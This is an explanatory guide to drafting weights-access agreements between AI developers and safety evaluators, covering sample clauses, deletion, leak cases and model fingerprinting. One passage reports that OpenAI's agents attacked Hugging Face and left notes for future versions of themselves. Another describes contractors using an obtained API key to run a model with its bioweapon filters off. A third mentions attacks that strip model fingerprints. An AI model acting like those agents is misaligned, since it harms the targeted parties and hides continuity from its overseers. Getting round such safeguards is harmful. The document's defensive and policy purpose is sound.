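Working memory means the server's main memory and the memory on its accelerators. The clause omits the word "necessary" and sets no maximum number of copies, because the number depends on storage settings that the people negotiating the contract are unlikely to know. The last sentence is included because the parties may have signed a general confidentiality agreement months earlier, when they were only exchanging documents, and could easily overlook it. If that agreement bans copying and is still in force, the evaluator will still breach it by loading the model.

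> *Users and purpose.* Only the people named in the schedule may use the weights, each through a personal account, and only for the tests that the schedule lists. Those tests do not count as reverse engineering. The evaluator must close a person's account on the day that person leaves the project.

The sentence on reverse engineering is there because standard protective clauses can prohibit the evaluation itself. Terms.Law recommends a clause against systematically querying a model to extract its capabilities, but evaluators measure capabilities by querying the model systematically. Another of its clauses forbids using outputs or gradients to reconstruct the architecture, which evaluators could breach by recording activations, since these reveal the model's width.

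The user list also has to stay current, so an agreement can require both routine procedures for granting and removing access and periodic reviews. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the routine procedures handle the vast majority of changes, and the reviews catch what the procedures miss.

### Keys, derived material and exports

> *Keys.* Each party holds one share of the decryption key, and the parties combine the shares only on a readable machine. Nobody may write the complete key to a disk, and the evaluator must erase it from memory once the model has loaded. The developer must supply its share within two hours of a request unless it has suspended access under this agreement.

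Many definitions of confidential material would cover the 800 GB file but not the 32-byte key that unlocks it, so the key needs its own clause. The two-hour deadline protects the evaluator, because without it a developer could end the evaluation after any restart by not answering the phone. Both custodians can see each release in the key log, and the obligation ends when they destroy their shares of the key.

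Erasing the key makes it harder for the evaluator to save a fine-tuned version. The server can encrypt that version with a public key, which locks files but cannot open them. Both custodians are then needed again to read the file.

> *Derived material.* Any file that could be used to run the model, or an altered version of it, counts as weights. Recorded activations, logits and gradients count as internal data. The evaluator owns answers, scores, trained probes and notes, but must keep confidential any design details these reveal.

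This clause can be too narrow or too broad. A definition limited to "the weights file" might miss lower-precision versions, which Terms.Law lists among the things to protect. Terms.Law also recommends settling who owns any "discoveries" made while using the model. If the clause gives them all to the developer, they may include the evaluator's main safety finding.

> *Egress.* Data may leave the controlled environment only through the gateway named in the schedule, to the listed destinations and within the listed limits. Both custodians must approve any larger export in writing, and each approval covers one file.

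A simpler rule, "no confidential information may leave", would stop the evaluator from taking away its own results to write up. Numerical limits are easier to obey because all outgoing traffic has to pass through a gateway machine, which can refuse a file that is too large. If each approval covers only one file, an exception for an urgent export can't become a permanent way to take files out.

### Logs and outside companies

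> *Logs.* The evaluator must record every login, key release and export, with the time, account, destination, size and hash. Each custodian must review these records every working day and may use them only for security. The records must not contain prompts or answers. Both parties must delete the records after 12 months.

This clause keeps the evaluator's questions private and also requires someone to read the records. Thieves once used a stolen METR key for three weeks. The developer was rejecting requests for exceeding a usage limit, but METR's internal dashboard did not show those rejections to all users, so few people could see that evidence. A daily review would take a few minutes for a server with seven users.

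> *Subcontractors and cloud providers.* No other company may hold readable weights or either share of the key unless the schedule names that company. The evaluator is responsible for what its subcontractors and providers do with the weights.

Confidentiality agreements often allow sharing with "affiliates, agents and advisers", which could give access to companies the developer has never heard of. Hurel and colleagues describe two incidents in which a supplier was the weak point, though neither involved model weights. A contractor working for Anthropic left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning its models. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and had used them to take large amounts of data.

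If the evaluator runs the model on a rented server, the schedule needs a separate entry for the cloud company. A cloud company that stores only the encrypted file poses much less risk, so the schedule can list its storage as encrypted-only.

### Notices, legal orders and expiry

> *Incident notice.* A party must tell the other party's custodian within four hours of having reason to believe that an unauthorized person may have weights, a key or access to an account. The first notice need only contain what the party knows. Giving notice is not an admission of breach.

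If the notice period began only at a "confirmed breach", a party could investigate for days before it had to tell anyone. METR first noticed a large increase in usage, then established that no evaluation explained it, and then traced it to a researcher's personal machine. Under this clause, METR would have had to give notice at the second step. The clause's last sentence makes early notice less risky for the party giving it. The obligation applies to both sides because an evaluator also needs to know if someone has stolen its questions from the developer.

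> *Disclosure required by law.* A party that receives a legal order to disclose or preserve weights or records must tell the other party first, if the law allows, and must disclose no more than the order requires. An order to preserve material suspends deletion only for that material, which the party must keep encrypted. Nothing in this agreement stops anyone from reporting a suspected violation of law to the authorities.

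Without an exception for legal orders, a fixed deletion date could force a party to break either the contract or the law. The Next Web reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general ordered the company to preserve evidence, including notes the agents had left for future versions of themselves. An evaluator's logs and fine-tuned models could also become evidence. If an order covers an encrypted weights file, the developer can keep the key so that the evaluator can preserve the file but not use it.

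> *Expiry.* Access ends at the time stated in the schedule, without further notice. The evaluator must delete all weights and internal data by the later date in the schedule. The duty to keep the weights secret continues for as long as they remain secret.

Two common alternatives work badly. If access ends on "completion of the evaluation", the parties may disagree about when that happened. A clause requiring the evaluator to "return all copies" works for paper drawings, but not for copies held in a backup system, which can't be returned.

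The two dates also need to be separate, because backups often remain for several weeks after the work ends. The duty of secrecy has to last beyond both dates, since the developer could lose trade secret protection if the evaluator no longer owes it confidentiality.

### A six-week agreement for the example model

Suppose the developer's first draft contains this clause:

> The recipient shall not copy, reproduce or duplicate the Confidential Information, in whole or in part, by any means.

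The parties replace it with the clauses above and fill in the schedule as follows. The numbers are choices for this example, not industry standards.

| Item | Agreed term |
|---|---|
| Readable weights | One server with eight accelerators, in a locked room with no internet connection |
| Encrypted weights | The same server's disk, the shared storage, and the machines that hold the backup and snapshot |
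| People | Five researchers and two administrators, plus a custodian and a deputy on each side |
| Tests | Question sets, activation probing, steering, and fine-tuning with up to three saved versions |
| Routine exports | 5 MB of text and 100 MB of internal data a day |
| Total exports | 6 GB over the whole evaluation, including approved exceptions |
| Incident notice | Four hours |
| End of access | 18:00 on day 42 |
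| End of deletion period | Day 72 |

In the earlier count, the evaluator's storage made ten full copies of the weights. Under this schedule, eight of them must be encrypted, and the two readable ones exist only in the server's working memory. The day-72 deadline allows for a backup system that keeps files for 30 days.

The text limit allows about 2,500 answers of 500 tokens each day, or 105,000 over the six weeks. If the evaluator uses its full allowance every day, it will export 4.4 GB, leaving 1.6 GB for exceptions, enough for one export of last-token activations from 42 of the model's 126 layers for 1,000 prompts. The 6 GB total is deliberately smaller than the 8 GB that the most compressed version of the model might occupy.

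The next table applies the original clause and its replacement to five events.

| Event | Under the ban on copying | Under the replacement terms | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server copies the weights into memory to run them | Breach | Allowed | Key log |
| The nightly backup copies the weights file | Breach | Allowed, because the file is encrypted and the backup machine is listed | Backup records |
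| A researcher makes a 200 GB compressed version to speed up the tests | Open to argument | Counts as weights, so allowed only on listed machines and encrypted when saved | Scan of the disks |
| A researcher sends 33 MB of activations to a laptop | Probably not a breach, since activations are not a copy of the weights | Allowed if the laptop is a listed destination; otherwise a breach | Gateway log |
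| A former employee logs in on day 20 | Not covered unless that person copies something | Breach, because the evaluator should have closed the account; notice due within four hours | Login log |

The ban treats the two harmless events as breaches but misses the most worrying of the five, in which the former employee could use the running model for hours without making another copy of the file. The replacement terms also let the developer respond proportionately. It can insist that the evaluator close one account and check what that person did, while the other researchers carry on.

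### Checking the draft against RUSI's list

Comparing the draft with the contractual controls that Hurel and colleagues list shows several omissions.

| Risk | RUSI's contractual controls | In the draft so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Intellectual property protection; destruction of data | Yes |
| Reconstruction of how the developer built it | Non-compete clauses; ban on logging answers for distillation | No |
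| Bypass of safety controls | Responsible disclosure agreement | No |
| Weaponisation | Prompt disclosure of dangerous capabilities; protection for good-faith research | No |
| Accidental exposure | Incident notice; joint security standards | Notice only |
| Stolen credentials | Breach notice; security assessment before access | Notice only |
| Access that outlasts its term | Expiry; termination procedures; checks for dormant accounts | Expiry only |

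One further clause can fill most of the gaps:

> *Security and findings.* The developer releases its share of the key only after the evaluator has passed the security assessment in the schedule. Both custodians must review the user list every week and close any account unused for 14 days. The evaluator must report any dangerous capability or way around the safeguards within 48 hours, then wait 30 days before publishing details that others could exploit. It may not use the model's answers to train another model.

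The draft still leaves out a non-compete clause, for which a cooling-off period for individual researchers is a narrower substitute.

The agreement also needs a term on manipulation of the model, the one risk that RUSI's list leaves out. In the example, a fine-tuned version with a hidden fault could end up in the developer's products. The agreement can forbid both the developer and the evaluator from loading any version from the evaluation into a system that serves customers. The developer loses nothing under this rule because it still has its original file.

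Some of the clauses are empty without a technical control behind them:

| Clause | Control that supports it | What happens without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled environment | A network with no route out | An administrator can copy the file to an unlisted machine unseen |
| Users and purpose | Personal accounts with hardware security keys | Anyone who ever learned the shared password can log in |
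| Keys | A split key, or attestation in a secure enclave | One person can unlock the weights alone |
| Egress | A gateway that blocks oversized transfers | The parties learn about a leak afterwards, if at all |
| Expiry | Login credentials that expire automatically | Access continues until somebody remembers to end it |

Other clauses depend mainly on people. No machine can decide whether a suspicious event warrants a phone call or whether a court order allows advance warning. The ban on training with the model's answers also relies on the evaluator keeping its promise.

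RUSI assigns every technical control to the developer and every contractual one to both parties. That works when the developer hosts the model. In the example, the evaluator runs the server, so the schedule must state who sets up each control, who pays for it and who tests it before the key arrives.

A party can also accept a duty that it lacks the means to carry out. When METR's key was stolen, METR could not have set a spending limit on that kind of key. It later added spending alerts to its keys "where possible". If an agreement makes the evaluator responsible for excessive use, the developer should first provide a way to cap that use.

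Terms.Law recommends audit rights and technical fingerprinting, or marking a copy so that its owner can trace it. A fingerprint could help the developer tell whether a leaked file came from the evaluator, but if it changes the weights, the evaluator will test a slightly different file from the one the public gets. The developer should disclose the marking and provide the hashes of both versions.

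### Limits on revoking access

The clauses so far mostly protect the developer. An evaluator needs some protection in return, starting with a limit on the developer's power to end a test that is going badly.

Terms written by a developer alone can give it almost complete discretion. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), the company may end the arrangement immediately if it determines that someone's participation exposes it or anyone else to a risk of liability or harm. It may also change the terms at any time. These terms were for grant applicants, not evaluators, but similar wording would be dangerous in an evaluation agreement. A serious safety finding can easily expose the developer to liability, which would give it grounds to end the agreement.

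> *Suspension.* The developer may suspend access immediately because of a security incident, a legal order or a serious breach. It must give written reasons within 24 hours and restore access when the cause ends. The end dates move later by the number of days lost. The developer may not suspend access because of a finding.

Developers have good reasons to resist a guarantee of uninterrupted access. If a thief may be inside the evaluator's network, the developer has to suspend access before it knows the facts, and a government order can force it to do the same. Keeping a model available can also take a lot of engineering work. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who described an early METR evaluation from the evaluators' side, recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment system while the evaluators wanted steady, fast access, and that both organisations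 kept changing their points of contact.

The sample clause therefore lets the developer act first and explain afterwards. It makes a pretext harder to sustain, but a company looking for a security concern can always find one. If a suspension lasts five days, access in the example ends on day 47. Credentials expire automatically, so the custodians must remember to reset them.

Developers can separate safety testing from other disputes. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking its commercial terms, it said it would keep providing API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*. This is a useful precedent for a clause that keeps an evaluation going during an unrelated disagreement, although OpenAI is a powerful competitor and a small non-profit might not get the same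 treatment.

### Protection for the evaluator's tests

When the developer hosts the model, the logs clause needs a counterpart:

> *Test material.* The developer may not read, keep or train on the evaluator's prompts and scripts or the model's answers. If a system records them by accident, the developer must tell the evaluator within two days and delete them within seven.

The developer can obey this clause, and the evaluator can test for a breach indirectly by including a few questions about invented facts that appear nowhere else, then checking whether the developer's later models answer them correctly. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, but a wrong one would prove little, because a model does not reliably memorise all of its training data.

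Developers want to keep prompts to diagnose faults, and because a pattern of suspicious queries may be the first sign of distillation or a stolen account. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the stored prompts with a key that requires both custodians, and to decrypt them only to investigate an incident. Some developers can also switch off retention altogether. METR mentions using public models with "ZDR enabled" (zero data retention), a setting under which the developer does not store prompts or answers.

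### Caps on liability

If a developer loses the weights of a leading model, the damage could far exceed what any non-profit can pay. Even METR's $71 million in recent commitments would probably cover only part of it. Unlimited liability therefore gives the developer a claim it could never fully collect. It also discourages careful evaluators from signing, but may not deter those that have few assets or have not read the clause.

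> *Liability.* Each party's total liability under this agreement is limited to $2 million. The limit does not apply to a party that deliberately steals, sells or publishes the other's confidential material. The developer may not bring a claim over a listed test that the evaluator carried out in good faith.

The $2 million cap is less than 3% of METR's recent commitments but could bankrupt a smaller group, so the parties might tie the cap to the evaluator's insurance instead. The final sentence corresponds to the good-faith research protection on RUSI's list. That protection matters most for tests that try to make a model misbehave, because a successful test may look like misuse in the logs.

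A developer can object that a liability cap makes the evaluator less careful, since others bear most of the loss. This is a fair objection for an evaluator with poor security and little reputation to protect. A higher cap for gross negligence would help, but the security assessment probably matters more, because it can prevent a leak whose damage no evaluator could afford to cover.

The parties should also check for indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), because these can undo a cap elsewhere in the contract. OpenAI's grant terms require participants to cover the company's losses from claims that their submissions infringed someone's rights. An evaluator that signs a similar promise should make it subject to the cap.

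### Freedom to describe the access

Readers can't judge an evaluation without knowing what the evaluator could see. Early agreements often let the developer control whether this was disclosed. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's pilot work on GPT-4 and Claude was all done under non-disclosure agreements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that results from pre-release testing were confidential or needed its approval.

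More recent agreements allow greater openness. OpenAI agreed to a public explanation of Apollo Research's conditions and limits, and Apollo considers this an essential part of their deal, TecnoAndroid reports. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. A shared format makes it easier to compare evaluations and to notice when an evaluator has left something out.

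> *Description of access.* The evaluator may publish what access it had and for how long, what it requested and did not receive, the dates of any suspension, and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It must send the developer this description seven days before publication so that the developer can correct errors. If the model is unreleased, the developer may delay publication until release or for 90 days, whichever is shorter.

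The agreement needs to state explicitly that evaluators may describe what access they lacked. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff that even confirming they do not have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. An evaluator under a general duty of confidentiality might therefore feel unable to say that it never received activations.

The clause should also cover evaluations that end early. To encourage participation in its pilot study of four developers, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. All four stayed, but readers would not have known if one had left. METR also gave the companies a draft a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval. The seven days in the sample clause are modeled on this.

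Developers worry that a description of access will reveal an unreleased model or invite unflattering comparisons with rivals. The permitted delay addresses the concern about unreleased models. To address the concern about comparisons, the evaluator can describe its access in general terms, such as "activations at every layer, on request", without giving the number of layers.

An evaluator may still hesitate to use these rights if it needs the developer's cooperation in future. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions in the pilot, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Requiring the evaluator to describe its access, instead of only permitting it, would help because the evaluator would not have to choose between candour and the relationship.

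## Ending access and responding to a leak

The expiry clause requires the evaluator to delete the weights by day 72 but doesn't define deletion. Confidentiality agreements usually tell the recipient to "return or destroy" all copies. Like a ban on copying, that wording is flawed because nobody can list every copy. If the evaluator has kept the saved weights encrypted, the parties can destroy the keys instead, which makes even forgotten copies unreadable. This doesn't work if somebody has already taken readable weights.

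### Copies that nobody can return or destroy

Returning a digital file gives the developer another copy of what it already has and leaves the evaluator's copies in place. Destroying those copies is also hard. In the running example, the evaluator's staff can delete the files they see, but the snapshot and the backup remain until their retention periods end.

Suppose a disk in the shared storage fails and the IT department exchanges it under warranty. The evaluator can't overwrite the failed disk, so the manufacturer now has whatever was on it. The researchers who later sign the deletion statement may not know about the exchange.

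Erased data can also remain on working disks. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the US government's current guidance on erasing data. NIST published this edition, SP 800-88 Revision 2, on 26 September 2025 to replace one from 2014. In the public draft from that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage but only 900 GB that the user can reach. The drive uses the rest to spread out wear, so old data can remain in places that ordinary commands don't overwrite. The hidden 124 GB could hold about 15% of the example file.

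The draft also assumes that an organisation knows where its sensitive information is, and warns that one that doesn't will probably lose control of some of that information. Keeping a promise to destroy "all copies" also requires knowing where they are.

### Destroying the keys instead

Cryptographic erase destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the data in place. It can take a fraction of a second, and it works on disks that the evaluator can't reach or has forgotten. According to the draft, it may be the only practical method for cloud storage, where the customer can't access the physical disks.

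It works only under certain conditions:

- The evaluator encrypted everything before saving it. If it switched encryption on in week two, readable data from week one may still be on the disks.
- The encryption is strong. According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, the final edition requires a security strength of at least 128 bits. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try every key of that length.
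- The parties destroy every copy of the key, including backups and any copy that somebody deposited for safekeeping. If another key protects the first one, destroying all copies of that second key also works.

With the split key in the example, the developer can make the encrypted file permanently unreadable without the evaluator's cooperation by destroying every copy of its own share. This works only if the developer erased the complete key after splitting it and nobody copied the key while it was in the server's memory. An administrator who had copied the key could still decrypt an old backup years later.

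The draft advised against relying on cryptographic erase when someone had backed up or deposited the keys outside the storage device, unless the organisation was highly confident about how it had managed them. According to NIST (2025), the final edition clarifies when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable. The split key in the example is externally managed, so evidence of who held each share matters as much as destroying the share.

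Ordinary encryption software often leaves keys on the same disk as the data, so the draft also recommends combining key destruction with another method unless the organisation is confident that it has found every copy of the key. For the example server, the evaluator could run the drive's built-in erase command after the parties destroy the key. This would also remove any readable weights that a crash had written to the disk. Repeated overwriting, which people once did with as many as 39 passes, adds little protection. The draft advises against shredding drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because data are now packed so densely. Melting or incinerating the drives is safer.

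The agreement can define deletion accordingly:

To delete the weights, the evaluator must destroy every key it holds that can decrypt them, clear readable copies from memory, and remove the encrypted files it can locate. The developer must destroy its share of each key at the same time. An encrypted copy left on a backup or a failed disk is not a breach if no key to it survives.

An honest evaluator can comply with this clause even if a disk is missing. The clause doesn't cover activations exported to a laptop, because the sample agreement doesn't require encryption there. The evaluator has to delete those files in the ordinary way or encrypt them from the start with a separate key.

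### A checklist for closing the evaluation

The parties should take the urgent steps when access ends at 18:00 on day 42. They can leave the remaining encrypted files until day 72, when the last backups expire.

| Item | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Close all seven user accounts and any service accounts on day 42 | A test login fails |
| API keys and access tokens | Cancel every one, including any that a person or program created during the evaluation | A list from the system that issues them, with cancellation times |
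| Decryption keys | Destroy both shares, all their backups, and the keys to fine-tuned versions | Key log and a statement from each custodian |
| Readable machines | Switch off the server, erase its disk and remove it from the register | Serial number, erase report and a final scan |
| Encrypted copies | Delete the files that staff can find; let backups and snapshots expire by day 72 | Storage and backup records |
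| Derived material | Delete activations, logits and gradients, including exported ones | Gateway log checked against each destination |
| Records to keep | Store the hash of the weights, scripts, prompts, answers, scores, probes, random seeds and software versions | An index with a hash for each file |
| Certificate | Both custodians sign, and list any exceptions | The evidence in the rows above |

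Readers may later question the evaluation's results, so the evaluator needs enough records to show how it obtained them. It doesn't need to keep the weights, because the developer can rerun a test on its own copy and use the hash to show that the file is the same. The parties have to agree on this before they destroy the keys, because a spare key could still decrypt the weights. A legal order to preserve a file postpones the destruction of its key.

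NIST's guidelines include a form for the certificate, with one certificate per device. BitRaser lists its main fields, such as the device's serial number, the erasure method, the tool and its version, the verification method, and the names and signatures of the people responsible. For key destruction, the record should also cover the encryption settings, the handling of the keys and any errors.

A certificate can show that the custodians destroyed the keys they knew about, but it can't prove that nobody made another copy. The key log and the limits on who could administer the server provide indirect evidence of whether anyone did, which is one reason to keep the logs longer than the weights.

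### What the contracts achieved after two leaks

Meta began taking requests for access to LLaMA in late February 2023. It approved researchers case by case and let them download the weights, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, about a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan (Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*). Computing describes this as the first leak of a major technology company's confidential AI model to the public.

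The approval process didn't contain the model for long. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, summarises their complaint that Meta's vetting seemed minimal. The terms gave Meta a possible claim against whoever broke them, but Meta is not known to have sued anyone over the leak. People who downloaded the files from a stranger had never agreed to those terms.

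In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan, and users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, as TechBriefly (2024) reported. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly" and had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

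The leaked file was a quantised (lower-precision) version, but it was still valuable. The Decoder reports that the model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly available model, in most early user tests.

Mistral has not published its terms with the customer, and no lawsuit over the leak is publicly known. Mistral traced the file to its source within days, which could help it decide whether to keep working with the customer but didn't get the model back. The case also shows why named individuals should sign, since a contract with a company may not directly bind the employee who posts the file.

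The two leaks are the closest public precedents because the developers deliberately gave the weights to outsiders, although neither leak resulted from a safety evaluation and both models were much less capable than those that evaluators test now. In both cases the agreement failed to prevent publication, and there is no sign that it led to any compensation.

### Access that went beyond the job

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), based on Anthropic's August risk report, describes a more recent incident that involved an API key rather than a weights file. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain the key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

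The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the access within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data, or broke into the company's core networks.

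Hurel and colleagues use the term "access persistence" for access that stays active after its authorised period, which attackers can exploit. The contractors' case was slightly different because their access went beyond its purpose, and there is no public sign that their contracts had ended. The remedy is similar in both cases, because an API key works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it or it expires, whatever the holder's assigned work. Closing the contractors' personal accounts might have left this key working.

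For an evaluation agreement, the developer should therefore limit each key to particular models, give it an expiry date, and search for all active keys when the work ends. The developer also needs usable logs. On the same contractor platforms, a setting that switched off the biological filters for 11 months also stopped that traffic from being recorded for review, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts for misuse. Anthropic's fast response in April is reassuring, but it began only after someone outside the company noticed.

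### Tracing a leaked copy through its marks

To trace a leaked file to one of several recipients, the developer has to put a different hidden mark in each copy.

One way to trace a leak is to give each recipient slightly different weights. For each recipient *i*, the developer draws a secret pattern *P_i* that contains +1 or −1 for every weight, and delivers *W* + *εP_i*, where *W* is the original set of weights and *ε* is a small number. If a file leaks, the developer subtracts *W* from it. Then, for each recipient, the developer multiplies each difference by the matching entry in *P_i* and averages the results. The average will be close to *ε* for the recipient whose copy leaked and close to 0 for the others.

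Ordinary fine-tuning and compression also change the weights, but changes unrelated to the pattern mostly cancel out. If a typical change is ten times as large as *ε*, the error in the average is about 10*ε*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of weights. For 400 billion weights, that is about *ε*/63,000, so the mark would still be easy to find. This is a best case, because it assumes that the developer has the leaked file and that the thief hasn't tried to remove the mark. Someone with two recipients' copies could compare them to find the differences. Someone who trained a new model on the leaked model's answers would end up with entirely different weights.

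A thief may also keep the file private and offer the model through a website. The developer can prepare for this by training each recipient's copy to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts, which researchers usually call a fingerprint. If an unmarked model would give each answer one time in 1,000, the chance that it matches on all five of five prompts is 10^-15.

Results from 2025 on whether such marks last are mixed:

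- Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 fingerprints into a small Llama model without making it noticeably worse. The fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning.
- Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, studied another kind of mark, a statistical pattern in all of a model's text. They found that existing methods did not reliably survive common changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models.
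- Nasery, Contente and colleagues, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, designed attacks to defeat fingerprints. The attacks completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful.

A watermark may identify a careless leaker, but a developer shouldn't count on it to catch a skilled thief. The file from Mistral carried a watermark, according to a statement by Mensch quoted in VentureBeat. It isn't publicly known whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer or how much compression and retraining it could have survived.

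Even a perfect mark identifies only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. It would identify the evaluator's copy even if a burglar had stole the file from the evaluator or someone at the developer had leaked that version before delivery. To make the evidence more convincing, the developer can give a neutral third party a hash of each recipient's pattern in advance, so that an evaluator would know the developer hadn't invented the match after the leak.

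A mark also can't stop a leaked copy from running. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) explain that a simple licence check wouldn't either, because anyone with the weights and code can find and remove it. They propose combining fingerprints with financial penalties, which they call "next-day security" because enforcement comes after the misuse. They list robustness under fine-tuning as an open problem.

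Knowing who leaked a model helps with discipline or a lawsuit, but it doesn't stop people from downloading the model. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked LLaMA files included the leaker's unique identifier. No other source is known to confirm this. If the report is correct, Meta had a direct clue to the leaker's identity, yet the files were still available days later.

### What the developer can still do after a leak

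The right response depends on what has escaped and how far it has spread.

| What escaped | What the developer can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| An encrypted weights file | Destroy the key before anyone obtains it | The thief keeps an unreadable file |
| An API key | Cancel the key and review how people used it | Answers that users have already saved |
| Recorded activations | Demand deletion and stop further exports | Anything a rival has learned from them |
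| Readable weights held by one known person | Seek an urgent court order and recover the devices | Copies that this person has already passed on |
| Readable weights on a file-sharing network | Ask websites to remove links, warn authorities, and prepare for misuse | Public availability |

A court order, or injunction, is most useful in the fourth case. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can order someone not to use or disclose a secret. In extraordinary circumstances, the judge can have the material seized without warning that person. Agreements often include a statement that a leak would cause "irreparable harm". This helps the developer ask for an injunction, but judges don't have to accept the statement.

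The case for an injunction is much weaker once the secret is public. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) concerned a program for decrypting DVDs that had spread across the internet. Less than four months after the program first appeared, an industry group obtained a preliminary injunction against a man who had republished it. A California appeals court reversed the order because the evidence didn't show that the information was still secret by then. With LLaMA, a developer would have had a few days at most to get an injunction before the weights spread.

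Damages have a different limit, set by the liability cap and the evaluator's ability to pay. The Act allows a developer to recover its losses and any additional profit that the wrongdoer made, and a judge can add up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious conduct. If the example model's secrecy was worth $500 million, the sample agreement's $2 million liability cap would limit recovery to 0.4% of the loss, and a small non-profit couldn't pay much more even without the cap. Insurance could raise the amount available, but probably not to anywhere near the full loss.

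An evaluator may worry more about losing access to future models than about a damages claim, because its work depends on that access. The threat of losing access gives a reputable organisation a strong reason to be careful, but it has less effect on an employee who is about to leave or a thief who broke in.

Prompt notice can prevent harm that a later payment can't repair. The four-hour deadline in the sample agreement gives the developer a chance to withhold its key share or find the first recipient before the file spreads. It also leaves time for official reports. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving theft of the weights. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Either deadline would be far too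 long for the contract, since the LLaMA files spread within days.

The developer could require a fixed payment if the evaluator reports a leak late, which would be easier to claim than the value of a lost model. Courts generally enforce such payments if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if they are a punishment. A large payment could also give an evaluator that had already missed the deadline a reason to stay silent. It would be better to keep the liability cap for a party that reports its own mistake, even late, and remove it for one that deliberately conceals a leak.
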